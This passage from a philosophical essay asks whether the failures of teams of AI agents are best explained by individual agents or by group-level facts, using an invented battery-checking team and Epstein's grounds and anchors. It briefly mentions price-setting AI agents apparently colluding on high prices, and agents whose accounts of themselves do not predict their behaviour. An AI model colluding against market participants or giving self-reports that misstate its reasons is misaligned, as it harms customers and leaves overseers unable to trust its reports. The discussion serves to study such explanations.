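Suppose G is "nobody matches the report to the product" and E is a wrong answer. The company tests two teams by producing G in three ways and running each version 100 times. The numbers are invented.

| How it came about | Wrong answers, team A | Wrong answers, team B |
|---|---|---|
| The planner never mentioned the job | 70 | 70 |
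| An edit removed the job from the checker's memory | 68 | 12 |
| The researcher and the checker each left the job to the other | 73 | 9 |
| Somebody did the job | 6 | 6 |

In team A, how the job came to be left undone barely matters, because the other two causes would have had the same result as the planner's omission. Someone who blamed the omission would wrongly expect that a more careful planner would have been enough. In team B, the agents usually notice and repair the gap unless the planner caused it. The planner's omission is therefore the better explanation there, and the vaguer statement about the team leaves out what the company needs to fix.

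Researchers can test which kind of team a company has by changing the model or the wording and rerunning the team hundreds of times, which they can't do with governments. At least some group patterns seem to be like team B, since high prices among price-setting agents depended heavily on the details of the prompt and the market. "The sellers colluded" would be a poor explanation of those prices without those details.

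An individualist may object that even a robust pattern depends on individuals. In every row of the table, the wrong answer still results from what particular agents did, and a patient investigator could list all the ways it might happen. List and Spiekermann accept the first point. The list is less satisfying, because someone has to know what belongs on it, and its entries may have nothing in common except that nobody did the job. If so, even an individualist with a complete list needs the group-level property to explain why the entries belong together.

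Some holists go further and argue that group-level explanations don't always need microfoundations, meaning an account of the individual-level processes underneath. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes this thesis from the thesis that group-level explanations are indispensable. Van Bouwel, in a history of the dispute, treats microfoundations as a major topic of the 1980s. Applying the thesis that they aren't always needed to AI teams looks risky. A company that accepted "nobody did the job" as a full explanation would be right about team A and misled about team B, and only tests that vary what individual agents do can distinguish the two.

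### Facts about groups that depend on more than their members

Brian Epstein's objection to individualism concerns what facts about groups consist of, rather than how to explain them. In *The Ant Trap*, he argues that a group's actions and intentions often depend on more than the actions and intentions of its members. Levine's *is social science too anthropocentric?* gives the example of the US Supreme Court. Whether the court is in session depends partly on the calendar, which isn't a fact about any judge.

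In Epstein's terms, facts like the date are the grounds of the group fact, and anchors are the facts that make them count as grounds. The anchors in this example include the way the Constitution organised the courts. *Epstein on Anchors and Grounds* explains that individualism therefore divides into two positions, one about grounds and one about anchors. The traditional dispute is about grounds, specifically whether facts about individuals are enough to determine every fact about groups.

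AI teams offer similar cases. Suppose the battery company's rules make a report official once the checker approves it and 24 hours pass without an objection from the safety manager. Another company has identical agents, but its reports become official only when a manager signs them. The agents in both companies could exchange the same messages and compute the same activations, yet only the first company would have certified the battery, and neither the logs nor the weights would show the difference.

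A team of AI agents is not fully inspectable, because even perfect logs and a complete understanding of the model would not reveal some facts about it. These facts are easy to record, since they are in company rules, contracts and laws, and an investigator can ask for them. But an engineer who set out to log everything the agents did would have no reason to include them.

The individualist can respond by widening the doctrine. The four-step argument already includes files, tools and networks in the agents' surroundings, so the individualist could add calendars and contracts. The wider doctrine would be much harder to refute, but it would be a weaker claim, because an explanation that includes contract law and the date is no longer only about individuals.

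Individualists can reply more narrowly by limiting their claim to properties that let a scientist generalise from one case to another, and holding that individuals and their relations realise all of those. Whether a report is official at noon or at midnight is probably not such a property. This reply seems adequate for explaining why the battery team got the wrong answer, since the 24-hour rule played no part in the error. It is less adequate for determining who is liable, because liability may depend on whether the company had certified the cell.

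### AI teams and human organisations

Human organisations are in some respects easier to explain than AI systems. A loan committee leaves a much thinner record, and nobody can rerun its meeting, but an investigator can question the members afterwards. They took part in the meeting and remember some of it, and their colleagues know well how they have behaved before. The investigator also has a lifetime's practice in explaining people by what they believe, want and fear. If a member says he was worried about his reputation, a listener immediately knows what else to expect of him.

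An investigator can question an AI agent too, by restoring its saved context. Its answer may not predict its behaviour well, as UK AISI's replays of Mythos 5 showed. People also act differently from what they say, but we know a good deal about when to expect it.

Some older agent software makes motives easy to read. The framework that Yan and colleagues built in 2023 works with BDI agents, whose programs store beliefs, desires and intentions as separate items. When such an agent adopts a plan, the log records it, and the framework can turn the entry into a first-person sentence about committing to a desire, which describes something the program did. A language model has no such list of beliefs. If the checker writes "I believe the citation is sufficient", that is text it sampled, and an investigator needs other evidence to connect it with the cause of the approval.

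The vocabulary people use for groups can also mislead them. Yan, Nardin and colleagues cite research showing that people explain a crowd of unrelated shoppers by circumstances, such as a sale, but explain friends shopping together by a shared wish, such as wanting to meet. With people, it is usually easy to tell these two kinds of group apart. When many copies of one model give a branch of code the same unusual name, they look as if they share a plan, but they may each be responding to the same circumstances. An investigator who relies on experience with human groups could easily attribute a shared intention to agents that had none.

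In a human organisation, people can often say why a colleague did something, but discovering that neither of two departments was responsible for a task takes work. In the battery team, the situation is partly reversed. The gap between the agents' jobs is visible in the planner's instructions, if someone logged them, but finding out why the checker accepted an old report may take new interpretability research. An investigator could therefore reasonably begin with the division of labour and examine the checker's reasons later, if at all.

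An individualist could begin in the same place, because who told whom to do what is a fact about individuals and their relations. The individualist can also measure how each agent responds to different inputs without making claims about its motives, as Baumann and Starnini did. But for most AI teams, the individualist still cannot explain what an agent did by what it believed and wanted, as Moen explained Ben's vote.
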